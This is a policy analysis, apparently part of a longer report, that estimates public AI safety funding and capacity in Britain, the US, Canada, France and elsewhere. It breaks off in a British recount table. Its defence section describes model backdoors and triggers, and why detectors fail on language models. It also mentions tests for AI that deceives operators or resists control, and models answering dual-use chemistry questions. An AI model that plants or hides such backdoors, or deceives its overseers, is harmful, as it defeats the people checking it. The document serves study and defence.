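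A useful record would start with the leading models companies released in a year and how many of them the institute tested beforehand. For each model tested, it would give the level of access, whether the testers had a version with reduced safeguards, and how many staff worked on it for how many days. It would also list the models that companies withheld from testing. An institute could publish most of this without revealing any test results, perhaps some months late to protect companies' launch plans. Readers could then tell whether 40 evaluations took a month each or an afternoon each.

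The same-rule test also applies to this record, because governments get early or special access to models to use them as well. The June order calls for wider access to covered frontier models, where appropriate, for federal agencies, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals and community banks. Much of that access is for cyber defence, which is hard to classify as wholly safety or wholly capability. But when a public body gets a new model early mainly to do its ordinary work faster, the access counts as support for capability, and a record that lists AISI's early access should list it too.

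## Universities, host institutions and other partners

Safety institutes list many partners, but the word covers three arrangements that a count has to treat differently:

- An institute pays a university for research. The cost is already in the institute's budget line.
- Another public body pays the university. The research is off-budget capacity for the government, though the institute may have no say in it.
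- An existing organisation hosts the institute, whose staff may be on the host's payroll and in its buildings. Here it can be hard to say where the institute ends and the partner begins.

AISI's Challenge Fund is probably a simple case of an institute paying for research. AISI leads the £5 million fund, which offers grants of up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The teams in ARIA's *Funded projects* instead get their money from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that backs high-risk research. Its Safeguarded AI programme pays specialists in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check how a system will behave. Oxford and Queen's University Belfast also take part in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for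 AI Security Research (LASR)* describes as a public-private partnership, but its funding belongs with security spending.

### Whose money is in the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, AISI's largest partnership, combines AISI's money with other funders' to pay for research into making advanced AI systems behave as people intend. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million. In February 2026 another £12 million brought the total to £27 million, and the first 60 projects won grants, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The project had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

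Adding the £27 million to AISI's budget would count AISI's own contribution twice and include money from companies and foundations, which isn't public spending. The table sorts the funders by the kind of money they provide. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, is a charity supported by governments and private donors.

| Funder | Kind of money | Published share |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Already in AISI's budget line | None |
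| UKRI and ARIA | Other British public money | None |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, through CIFAR | Foreign public money | C$1m (about £0.55m) |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | Foreign public money | None |
| OpenAI | Private | $7.5m (about £5.6m) |
| Amazon Web Services | Private, in kind | Up to £5m in cloud credits |
| Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and other companies, foundations and investors | Private | None |

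The two published cash contributions add up to about £6.2 million, or 23% of the total. AISI's share could be a small part of the remaining £21 million or most of it. AISI reports more than £15 million in grants on its website, which matches the Alignment Project's total at launch. If that is the same money, AISI's figure includes its partners' contributions.

Amazon's credits make the sum less certain. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists them as a separate form of support but doesn't make clear whether they are part of the £15 million. The Government of Canada (2025) put the launch total at C$29 million, or £15.9 million, and named Amazon among the investors, which suggests that the credits could be included. The average cash grant is about £370,000 if today's £27 million includes the full £5 million in credits, and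 £450,000 if it is all cash. Some support for companies is venture capital, given in return for shares. A count should leave this out because it isn't a grant.

If the money is spent evenly over two years, an AISI contribution of £5 million would leave its partners supplying £11 million a year, equal to 18% of AISI's £60 million budget. A contribution of £15 million would leave them supplying £6 million a year, or 10%. A recount of British government spending could add only the part of the partners' money that came from UKRI and ARIA, and neither contribution has a published figure.

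It is unclear whether the £27 million has already been awarded. In February the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* described the sum as "available" and announced a second round for that summer. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the fund's web page, later said that over £27 million had been "awarded" in the first round and that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely. If the later wording is right, little was left for a second round, and the £27 million is the total for one set of grants, not an annual rate of spending.

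### How the money reaches researchers

The Alignment Project's funders share one application process. The AI Security Institute (AISI) assigns each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, an expert who spends four weeks helping to improve the proposal. A panel that excludes the sponsors then assesses it. Each funder may also score applications by its own criteria, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. A successful applicant's university or other employer signs an agreement with the funder or funders paying for the grant, and usually receives the money monthly in arrears, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). A partner's contribution may therefore never pass through AISI's accounts. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, helps to administer OpenAI's contribution.

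Canada's C$1 million contribution to the Alignment Project shows how easily money passed through partners can be double counted. The Canadian government funds its safety institute's research programme at CIFAR. CIFAR commits C$1 million of that money to the Alignment Project, which includes it in its own total. The same dollars could appear in Canada's safety budget, CIFAR's research programme and a British-led fund. They may not have left Canada. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that CIFAR's share is paying for four Canadian projects at C$165,000 each for one year. The four cost C$660,000 in total, and the remaining C$340,000 would extend only two of them for a second year.

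AISI's main contributions to the Canadian projects are its expertise and its system for choosing among applications. It can also give funded teams continuing advice. If a sponsor spent half a day a month on each of the 60 projects, that would take 30 working days a month, or about one and a half full-time staff, whose salaries are already in AISI's budget.

### Institutes inside other institutions

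Canada's own institute funds older organisations and is partly hosted by them. The industry ministry leads it, and the National Research Council, the government's main research organisation, runs projects on official priorities such as cybersecurity. Most of the money goes to CIFAR, whose *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024) gives its share as C$27 million of the C$50 million the government had promised for AI safety. Over five years, the C$50 million averages C$10 million a year, about one-eleventh of AISI's current budget.

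The Canadian institute's budget already includes the C$27 million for CIFAR's safety research, so only what CIFAR and the universities supply beyond that is off-budget. Three of the four researchers leading the Alignment Project's Canadian grants hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which are funded by a separate national AI strategy. If the chairs pay for some of the time these researchers spend on safety, that time adds to the capacity covered by the institute's budget. But the strategy exists mainly to strengthen Canadian AI, so that share may first have to be subtracted from what is counted as capability funding.

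The earlier grants were smaller. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes ten projects that received C$100,000 each for one year, with each grant supporting up to two postdoctoral researchers. Two postdocs would normally cost more than that a year, including benefits, so the host universities may well be covering part of the cost.

Singapore's government turned the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University into its AI safety institute in 2024. The centre had opened two years earlier with S$50 million of public money to study technologies such as privacy-preserving data sharing. Some of that money paid for work the centre would have done anyway, so the figure is too high as a measure of AI safety spending. But it also leaves out some of the institute's resources if the university pays for some of the professors, buildings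 and doctoral students. Only a record of staff time would show which error is larger.

South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large government-funded laboratory, and planned to have about 30 staff. The size of ETRI's contribution depends on which of the institute's costs it pays, and the term "host" doesn't specify them. If ETRI covers only offices and administration, at an assumed £15,000 per person, it contributes £450,000 a year for 30 staff. If it also pays their salaries, at an assumed £80,000 each, it contributes £2.85 million a year.

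Japan's institute also began within an existing agency, the Information-technology Promotion Agency, in February 2024. The agency already worked on computer security and answers to the economy ministry, while several other ministries help to steer the institute. A list of participating ministries doesn't show whether their officials only attend steering meetings, much like members of the American TRAINS taskforce, or work at the institute full-time, more like secondees.

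Hosting can save a new institute a lot of time, because it has a payroll, secure computers, lawyers and colleagues from its first day. But if ETRI only moved ten researchers who were already testing AI systems into the new institute, South Korea would have no more people testing AI systems than before.

### France's institute without a budget

France's National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) is the hardest case for a comparison of budgets. The government announced it in January 2025 as a federation of four existing bodies, without creating a new legal entity or giving it a budget of its own. The members are:

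- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national research institute for computing
- LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing
- PEReN, a government team of data scientists that helps to regulate online platforms

The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate steer it.

A table of institute budgets would put France at zero, even though ANSSI and LNE can test AI systems without a budget line for INESIA. Adding up the budgets of INESIA's members would be worse, because Inria alone spends hundreds of millions of euros a year, nearly all of it on other subjects. A sensible figure would be the cost of the staff and equipment that the members use for safety work.

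It is harder to tell how much of this is new. INESIA's job is to analyse systemic risks to national security, support AI regulation, and evaluate the performance and reliability of models. Its members already did much of this separately: LNE had tested AI systems for years, ANSSI had advised on the security of generative AI, and PEReN had examined algorithms for regulators. Joint work is the most likely addition. A cybersecurity agency knows which attacks matter and a measurement laboratory knows how to make a test repeatable, so together they could design a better test than either would alone. France also took part in tests of AI agents with other countries' institutes in 2025, which is easier with one national team. But it had joined the international network of institutes before INESIA existed, so its membership isn't a result of the federation.

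Suppose each of INESIA's four members assigns five people to its work, at €100,000 per person per year. INESIA then has €2 million a year of capacity. If half of these people were doing much the same work before 2025, capacity has grown by only €1 million a year since then, plus whatever the members gain by working together. The €2 million figure is appropriate for comparing INESIA with AISI's resources today, and the €1 million figure for claims about growth.

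An entry of zero for INESIA would therefore be too low, but its list of four respected members is weak evidence of how much capacity it has. Reports of joint tests that identify the staff, models and methods involved would be far better evidence, as would members' accounts that record time spent on the federation. Until such evidence is available, "unknown" is a more accurate entry than either zero or the sum of the members' budgets.

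### The American centre's partners

The American centre has a strong reason to look for help. NIST noted in December 2025 that the administration's AI Action Plan gave the centre seventeen tasks, including work on security, voluntary standards and foreign AI systems. The centre's $10 million in funding comes to less than $600,000 per task.

Guest researchers, like other borrowed staff, count towards the centre's own capacity if it directs their work. If a federal research grant pays a guest's salary, that money is already in another agency's figures.

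The centre's consortium is much harder to value. It started in February 2024 with more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations, which were to help develop ways to measure and improve AI safety. If each gave one person for one day a month, 200 members would supply the equivalent of about ten full-time staff, but they would supply almost nothing if most only joined a mailing list. Membership also appeals to companies that want to hear about standards early, so a long list of members may reflect the centre's importance to industry more than the work members do for it.

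University safety research that other agencies fund is easier to find. In 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy set up a $20 million programme on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, whose first awards totalled $10.9 million. These grants add to American safety capacity, but the centre doesn't direct them, and only the NSF's share is government spending. The federal tally of AI research may already include that share. If it does, a comparison that treats the whole tally as capability spending should count the share as safety spending instead. The same-rule test also requires counting the NSF's other AI grants. Each of its national AI research institutes typically gets about $20 million over five years, as much as the entire safety programme, though some of those institutes also study trustworthy AI.

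Schmidt Sciences (2025), a nonprofit founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, had awarded more than $10 million to 27 AI safety projects by July 2025, not counting its support for the Alignment Project. That is nearly as much as the NSF's first awards, though none of it is government spending.

The clearest example of a partner doing work for the centre is DualChem, a set of 600 questions that Scale AI published in October 2026 on dual-use chemistry, meaning knowledge that could help someone make either a useful material or a dangerous one. The questions are realistic and their purpose is ambiguous, whereas earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests. Experts wrote the questions and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

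Scale tested about 30 leading models. They typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. Models answered most of the questions even when they identified a possible dangerous use. Refusals did not become more common as the risk rose and the benefit fell, although Scale's researchers had expected them to. The accuracy figures suggest how much a model might help a novice, but only a study with novices could measure that.

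Scale and the centre worked under a cooperative research and development agreement announced in February 2025. Federal law lets a government laboratory contribute staff, equipment and facilities to such an agreement but not pay the private partner, so Scale's work was a contribution in kind. If each question took ten hours of expert time at $100 an hour (both assumptions), the questions cost $600,000, or 6% of the centre's budget. Running the models and analysing the answers would add to that.

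Scale did much of the work on DualChem, but the government chose the subject, so the project would count as more than outside help. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company asked which area of national security to start with, and officials picked chemistry. He also said Scale could build similar tests in any other area the government cared about. The offer is valuable to a centre with $10 million, but testing is part of Scale's business, and the company has good commercial reasons to become the government's supplier. Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Government testers would be wise to check a partner's questions and scoring themselves before they rely on the results.

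### Who chooses the questions

The main argument against counting unpaid partners is that an institute can't direct their work. If a company offers AISI a new model, AISI can put its own staff to work on it within the week, but it can't make a Stanford physicist with an Alignment Project grant drop a study of training methods to look for biological risks. Even a large number of partners working on safety may leave the most urgent questions unanswered.

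The objection is strong for testing but weaker for research. Yonatan Kahn of the University of Toronto, one of the four Canadian grant holders, plans to use simulated data from particle physics to study how AI systems learn. A testing team with a deadline would be unlikely to propose this project. The work may prove useless for safety, but nobody knows which approach will succeed, so there is some value in funding people who don't all share the institute's assumptions.

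Another of the four projects is closer to an institute's daily work. Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is studying how to estimate the chance of very rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a million requests, independently each time. The probability that a test of 10,000 requests finds no failure at all is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.99.

The test would miss the problem 99% of the time, yet a service that handled 100 million requests a day would fail on about 100 of them. A better statistical method could improve every test an institute runs, even if the institute had no part in choosing the project.

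In Canada, the National Research Council runs government-directed projects, while researchers choose their own questions at CIFAR, which receives more than half of the C$50 million. AISI seems to make a similar distinction through the length of its grants, since short grants suit an institute that needs answers soon and longer ones give researchers time to explore. It recommended four to six months for Alignment Project work that it pays for directly, and six to 24 months for the project in general.

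Partners that are independent of the institute may still depend on AI companies. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* raised this concern when the Alignment Project began, pointing to the project's heavy reliance on corporate partners. A researcher who hopes for another grant may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass the company that paid for the last one.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* answers part of this concern. The company promised not to influence the selection process and said its money would support projects that experts had already vetted. It argued that outside researchers should test different assumptions in case today's main methods fail. This is a good argument for independent research, and a company that wanted only flattering results would probably seek them less publicly. But the promise covers only OpenAI's part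 in choosing projects. The fund's rules let each funder apply its own criteria, and AISI told applicants that restrictions on publication would depend on the project and who funded it.

The best evidence of a partner's independence is in the grant agreement. If researchers can publish without the funder's approval, the public gets work that an institute can't easily produce itself, including criticism of the institute's own tests. A grant is less valuable, even if it is larger, when a company can delay or block publication. A count of government capacity can list these terms beside the amount of each grant, along with who chose the research question.

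## Assurance work paid for by defence and intelligence budgets

Defence and intelligence agencies have far more research money than any safety institute, and some of it pays for work that would be useful to an institute. NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the federal tally of AI research, attributes $664.4 million of the AI category for fiscal 2026, or 36%, to the Pentagon and the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency. Most of that probably pays for making military AI more capable. But if only 2% paid for the kind of testing that CAISI does, that would be $13 million, more than CAISI's budget.

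### Four purposes

Military and intelligence AI assurance is assurance work for which a defence ministry, an intelligence agency or a nuclear weapons agency pays. It has four main purposes:

- Making the state's own AI reliable. A navy might want to know whether software that recognises ships still works in fog.
- Protecting that AI from attack. An enemy might tamper with the training data so that the software ignores ships with a certain marking.
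- Measuring dangerous capabilities in commercial models, such as whether a chatbot could help someone build a nuclear weapon.
- Keeping advanced AI aligned with human intentions, so that a very capable system doesn't deceive its operators or resist their control.

AISI's job already includes measuring dangerous capabilities and keeping AI aligned, so defence spending on either serves a safety institute's public aims. Protecting AI from attack serves those aims when the methods also work on civilian models. For example, a hospital could use a method for finding hidden flaws in a model as well as an army could, but it would have no use for a way to stop jammers from confusing one type of drone.

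Reliability work is the hardest to count as safety capacity. Civilians are safer if a targeting system makes fewer mistakes, but the danger from its mistakes exists only because armed forces chose to use it. Governments set up safety institutes, by contrast, mainly to deal with models that companies build. Good test results also encourage commanders to use more AI, so under the same-rule test some reliability work counts as capability spending.

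### Large budgets and small awards

Broad American budget figures are easy to find. Those in the table come from NITRD, the Department of War's (the Pentagon's new name) *FY 2027 President's Budget* (2026), and Martin's *Breaking Down the DOD’s Chief Digital & AI Office Budget for FY25* (2025). DARPA is the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the Energy Department's weapons agency.

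| Body or activity | Amount | Year and status |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA, all research | $5,039.4m | Fiscal 2027 request |
| DARPA, AI research | $241.8m | Fiscal 2026 request |
| Rest of the Pentagon, AI research | $340.3m | Fiscal 2026 request |
| NNSA, AI research | $82.3m | Fiscal 2026 request |
| Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office | $139.9m | Fiscal 2025 |
| Operational testing of all weapons | $112.4m | Fiscal 2027 request |

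The rows overlap and cover different years, so they shouldn't be added together. None of them is a figure for AI assurance spending. NITRD's AI category has six focus areas, including "Security and resilience", which covers research on how to interpret and control AI systems. NITRD doesn't break down the category's spending by focus area.

Individual awards are much smaller. One contract under DARPA's SABER programme, which deals with attacks on military AI, is worth $3.9 million to BAE Systems (Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). That is 39% of the American centre's annual budget, though the contract may last several years and the public gains little from it directly. Researchers have mostly fooled AI systems in laboratories, where they control the data completely, according to DARPA's *Sharpening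 AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), so their results may be a poor guide to how a drone would perform in the field. A SABER red team with its own attack tools will test autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles that could enter service within one to three years (ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*).

Other DARPA work on reliability could be more widely useful. The CLARA programme combines machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software draws conclusions using explicit logical rules that people can check (Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*). Each award is worth up to $2 million over 24 months, and recipients must release their software under an open-source licence, according to *Every DARPA AI Program You Can Apply To in 2026*,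 a guide from Granted, a company that helps people apply for grants. A related programme, AI Quantified, seeks mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do and when it will do it (Granted).

A $1.8 million DARPA project comes closer to alignment. Testers usually list bad behaviours and check for each one, so they can miss behaviours nobody thought to list. For this project, a company will instead build a simulated market, give an AI system incentives to trade in it and watch what it does, without looking inside the model (Granted's *DARPA's Biggest Single-Tranche AI Award This Cycle* (2026)). A system that had learned to mislead other traders might do so in the simulation even if it had passed every test for deception.

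AI Forge, which DARPA and the National Science Foundation run in collaboration with CAISI, is the programme most like a safety institute's own research. It will pay university teams to work on interpretability, control of AI systems and resistance to attack. Companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies helped choose its 15 research problems, which include how people can keep meaningful control of more capable future systems. But DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) also presents the research as a way to speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. It would be reasonable to count AI Forge as safety work, but the count should record that motive.

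The Pentagon's AI office mainly works on reliability. Its COBRRA software monitors models in use for unusual inputs and for data drift, a gradual change in incoming data that makes predictions less accurate (ExecutiveGov). The office has also planned pilots of a toolkit for responsible AI and new tools for safety testing, and is consolidating the funding for such work (HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities*). The same activity may therefore appear under a different budget heading next year.

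The Department of War's request would cut the budget for operational testing, which checks weapons under realistic conditions, by two-thirds, from $336.1 million to $112.4 million. This budget covers tests of ships and missiles as well as AI, and some tests may move to other budgets, so the cut is weak evidence about AI testing.

The National Security Agency announced its AI Security Center in 2023, mainly to help the government and defence companies protect AI systems from theft and tampering. In 2024 the centre and agencies from Britain and other allies published guidance on using AI securely, so the public has had some benefit from its work. The centre's costs are in the secret part of the intelligence budget. The agency now does more than protect AI systems, as its director also decides which commercial models fall under the June 2026 executive order.

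### TrojAI and the search for hidden triggers

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, began its TrojAI programme in 2020. A trojan, or backdoor, makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, by Majurski, Juba and colleagues, gives the example of an attacker who adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to a model's training data and labels them as speed limit signs. The model then works normally until someone puts a yellow square on a real stop sign. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives a military example, in which a model that tells soldiers from civilians classifies anyone with a certain patch as a civilian.

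TrojAI's testers built large sets of models, some clean and some with trojans, and challenged outside teams to tell them apart (Resilience Media (2026)). IARPA posted the results on a public leaderboard. The teams worked on finished models because an organisation that buys or downloads a model often can't inspect its training data.

The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two methods of detection that emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, but in a large one the traces of a trojan are too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards from the misbehaviour to the trigger. For an image model, a detector can search for a patch that makes the model give the same wrong answer to many pictures. If a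 very small patch is enough, the model may well have a trojan. Trigger inversion takes far more computing than weight analysis, but it was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew.

Language models defeated both methods. Suppose a trigger is a sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The number of possible triggers is

50,000⁵ ≈ 3.1 × 10²³.

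A computer that tried a million possible triggers a second would need about 10 billion years. Real detectors search more efficiently, but an attacker can also use a trigger with no fixed wording, such as an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved "security crisis".

TrojAI researchers found that a detector that worked on images often failed on text, and they found no way to remove a trojan and be sure that the model was clean. Models also had "natural" trojans, which they acquire without an attacker by learning a false shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. Attackers can exploit natural trojans too, and these trojans make it harder to tell a tampered model from a merely flawed one. However, Reese and colleagues found that some methods for detecting trojans can also help find and fix ordinary safety flaws.

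TrojAI's work is useful to a safety institute. AISI and Anthropic studied how easily an attacker can install a backdoor in a language model, while TrojAI's teams tried to find backdoors that were already there. At least ten members of TrojAI's test teams came from NIST, the American centre's parent agency. The programme has ended, so a count of spending in fiscal 2027 would include none of its cost, although its public datasets and the knowledge gained remain part of America's safety capacity.

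### Testing models for nuclear risk

The NNSA's best-known work on commercial AI is a partnership with Anthropic that began in 2024. The agency's specialists tested whether Anthropic's model, Claude, could help someone make a nuclear weapon. They then listed signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones, such as those about nuclear medicine. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that sorts conversations into these two groups.

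Anthropic reported in 2025 that, on several hundred artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones. This is a good result, but a small test can't rule out a troublesome number of false alarms. Suppose 150 of the prompts were harmless and the true rate of false alarms was 2%. The chance of seeing no false alarms at all would be

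(1 − 0.02)¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A false alarm rate close to 2% would be hard to rule out, and at that rate a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects would produce 20,000 false alarms. In real use, the classifier flagged some harmless conversations, including some about news from the Middle East.

Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA could have done this alone, because Anthropic's engineers don't know which details matter most to a weapons designer and the NNSA can't publish everything it knows. The work may have cost very little. Five specialists for six months, at an assumed $350,000 a year each, would cost $875,000, about 1% of the $82.3 million that NITRD records for the agency's AI research. That figure has grown by 37% since fiscal 2024, but much of the research presumably applies AI to the agency's own weapons work, so the growth doesn't show whether the agency is spending more on tests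 of commercial models.

### Britain's laboratory and defence rules

The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) has the clearest budget of the British programmes. The government launched it in November 2024 with £8.22 million. Sims's *Government signposts all-new Laboratory for AI Security Research* lists among its partners GCHQ and its National Cyber Security Centre, the Foreign Office, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), AISI, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and Plexal, a company that runs programmes for start-ups.

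If LASR spent the £8.22 million in one year, that would equal 14% of AISI's £60 million. Spread over two years, it would equal 7% a year. If AISI contributed any money or staff, its budget line already includes them.

The laboratory's mission covers risks "to and from AI" (The Alan Turing Institute), so its work ranges from protecting AI systems to defending against people who misuse them. Oxford's part includes research on AI supply chains and an initial group of ten doctoral students (University of Oxford). At an assumed £40,000 a year each, the students would cost £400,000 a year, which is a cheap way to train people AISI and GCHQ might both want to hire later.

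LASR also has commercial aims. The government expected its first investment to attract substantial money from industry (University of Oxford's *New national laboratory partnership for AI security research*), and one of the laboratory's stated goals is to commercialise research (LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth*). The government and Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, both sponsored a later programme for small companies that work on the security of AI supply chains (Plexal's *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups*). Cisco's money should be counted separately, as a private contribution. Public money that helps a start-up sell its product is partly industrial support, even if the product makes AI more secure.

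Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory, has worked on AI assurance since before AISI existed. In 2021 it published an introductory guide to assuring AI and autonomous systems. The time its scientists give to LASR is safety capacity outside AISI's budget, but its tests of the armed forces' own equipment are mostly for reliability.

The UK Ministry of Defence issued its rules on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. They apply the ministry's ethical principles to AI projects throughout their life and require senior officers to take responsibility for the use of AI in their organisations. Rules like these can lead to a great deal of testing that has no separate budget. If a £100 million drone project spends 3% on testing its AI, the £3 million appears in the accounts as part of the cost of the drone. Anyone adding up this spending would have to go through the projects one by one,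 and most of the testing they found would concern reliability.

### Sorting one DARPA budget line

DARPA requested $360.5 million in fiscal 2026 for Emerging Opportunities, its budget line for basic research. How much of that counts as AI safety spending depends on how safety is defined. HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities* divides the line into five projects, which range from medicine to microelectronics. It mentions "AI assurance" once, in the largest project, which covers mathematics and computer science, and gives no dollar figure for it.

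A narrow definition of safety covers only work that mainly reduces the risks from advanced AI to the public. A broad one covers anything that makes an AI system more reliable, secure or controllable. Applied to the nine kinds of work that HigherGov names in the mathematics and computing project, they give different results:

| Kind of work | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| AI assurance | Some or all | All |
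| Trusted algorithmic decision-making | Probably none | All |
| Protecting users of mixed reality, translating old code into safer languages, listing software components | None | Only if ordinary software security counts |
| AI for mathematics, scalable AI reasoning, modelling and simulation, judging scientific claims | None | None |

The project must receive at least $72 million, because the largest of five parts can't be smaller than the average. As an illustration, if it received exactly that and divided it equally among the nine kinds of work, each would get $8 million. The narrow definition would then count up to $8 million, and the broad one $16 million, or $40 million with ordinary software security. The narrow figure would equal 80% of the American centre's budget, and the $40 million figure would be four times that budget.

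DARPA created this budget line in fiscal 2026 by merging older ones, so HigherGov's chart shows nothing for earlier years and is also easy to misread as showing growth. The Department of War's figures show that DARPA's basic research funding fell slightly, from $366.2 million in fiscal 2025 to $357.6 million in 2026.

### Whether to count defence work at all

The best reason to count defence assurance is that a civilian institute would otherwise often have to do the same work itself. TrojAI's datasets are as useful to AISI as they would be if a university had made them. Defence agencies also employ people with security clearances, who can compare a model's answers with classified information about real weapons programmes. An institute without such staff might see a model describe a dangerous process fluently and not realise that the description is wrong.

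A strong objection to counting secret assurance work at full value is that its results don't help anyone else. If an intelligence agency learns that a model can find flaws in power grid software but tells neither the developer nor the grid operators, neither is any safer. A secret test can still reduce risk if the developer hears enough to fix the model. The nuclear classifier worked that way, since its users never needed to see everything the NNSA knows about weapons.

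An intelligence agency's aims may also differ from a safety institute's. The agency might prefer to keep quiet about a weakness in a foreign model so that it can exploit it later, whereas a safety institute would normally want the developer to fix it. The National Security Agency has both interests, because it protects American systems and spies on foreign ones, and outsiders can't tell which interest prevails in a given case. Work aimed at exploiting weaknesses shouldn't count as safety work, even if it uses the same tests.

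Defence agencies have no general duty to warn the public about commercial AI, but safety institutes do not publish everything they find either. AISI withholds results that could help attackers, and the American centre has stopped publishing its reports. How an agency used a result is therefore a better guide to the result's public value than which budget paid for the test.

A reasonable count of the government's safety capacity would therefore include defence work on dangerous capabilities and alignment. It could list work on protection from attack separately, counting only methods that civilian users can obtain, and would leave out reliability testing of military systems. As with the TRAINS taskforce, an institute's own total should include defence work only if the institute directs it.

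### What classification hides

Some American research budgets are published only as totals. DARPA requested $974.0 million in fiscal 2026 for a single project, DAT-06 (Forecast International, *DARPA’s Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization*, 2026), about a fifth of the agency's total for the year. The project pays for classified programmes that public budget documents don't describe, according to HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development*. The Department of War's request for fiscal 2027 includes $8,960.3 million for a "Classified Organization", with no further detail.

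If 0.1% of that $8,960.3 million went to AI safety, the amount would be $9.0 million, nearly as much as the American centre's whole budget. If 1% did, it would be $89.6 million, more than AISI gets. The share could also be zero, so the total doesn't show whether the United States spends enough on AI safety.

The same secrecy covers spending on AI capability, so a comparison that includes a guess about secret safety work should also include one about secret work on AI for surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons. There is no obvious reason to expect safety's share of AI spending to be larger in secret budgets than in public ones, so counting secret budgets might not make the imbalance look smaller.

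Even the federal tally of AI research may leave out intelligence agencies. NITRD lists IARPA and the National Security Agency as participants, but its tables have no row for either, and neither is on its list of organisations covered by the Pentagon's total. The official figure may therefore never have included TrojAI's cost.

Secrecy also hides duplication. Two agencies might run nearly the same test of a model without knowing it, and their combined spending would overstate what the government learned. One agency might also have found a serious danger that AISI is still looking for. Even published budget figures could not show whether either had happened.

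A government could often release staff and spending totals without revealing any method or result. Auditors with security clearances could add up the staff-months that secret agencies spend on testing commercial models and publish only the total. In Britain, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which already examines the agencies' spending in private, could ask for the same figure.

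## A recount for the United Kingdom and the United States

The tables below cover one year in each country, 2026/27 for Britain and fiscal 2026 for the United States. They count only public money and value computing and staff at their cost to the government. "Measured" means a public document gives the sum, "inferred" means the sum follows from published figures, and "assumed" means at least one important part, such as a share or a headcount, is a guess. Model access is listed in its own column without a price.

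### Safety work in Britain

AISI's £60 million is the only large British entry with a firm source. DSIT described the money as enough to "maintain current operations", but its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress update, said the money would expand the institute's work. The first description fits better, since AISI had £66 million the year before.

The update also lists an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, meant to build a British market for testing AI systems. The low estimate leaves it out because DSIT may also use the fund to help businesses adopt AI. The update gives no budget for two other items, which the table omits: a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, and a research programme on secure AI computers that DSIT, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre set up together.

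Information about staff on loan is almost as scarce. UKRI reports that it helps fund fellows who work inside DSIT, the media regulator Ofcom and other bodies on subjects that include AI safety. However, AISI may not have any such placements.

| Item (£m) | Low | High | Source and method | Mark | Model access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's budget line | 60.0 | 60.0 | DSIT's research plan | Measured | Over 30 models tested; voluntary |
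| Supercomputer time | 0.6 | 12.0 | 1% to 20% of Isambard-AI at full cost | Assumed | Mainly open-weight models |
| Lent staff | 0 | 0.8 | Up to ten people at £80,000 | Assumed | Through AISI |
| UKRI and ARIA money in the Alignment Project | 0 | 7.9 | What remains after AISI and two known funders, over two years | Assumed | None reported |
| ARIA's own safety research | 2.2 | 11.0 | 1% to 5% of ARIA's £220m in DSIT's plan | Assumed | None reported |
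| AI Assurance Innovation Fund | 0 | 3.7 | DSIT's £11m over three years | Assumed | None reported |
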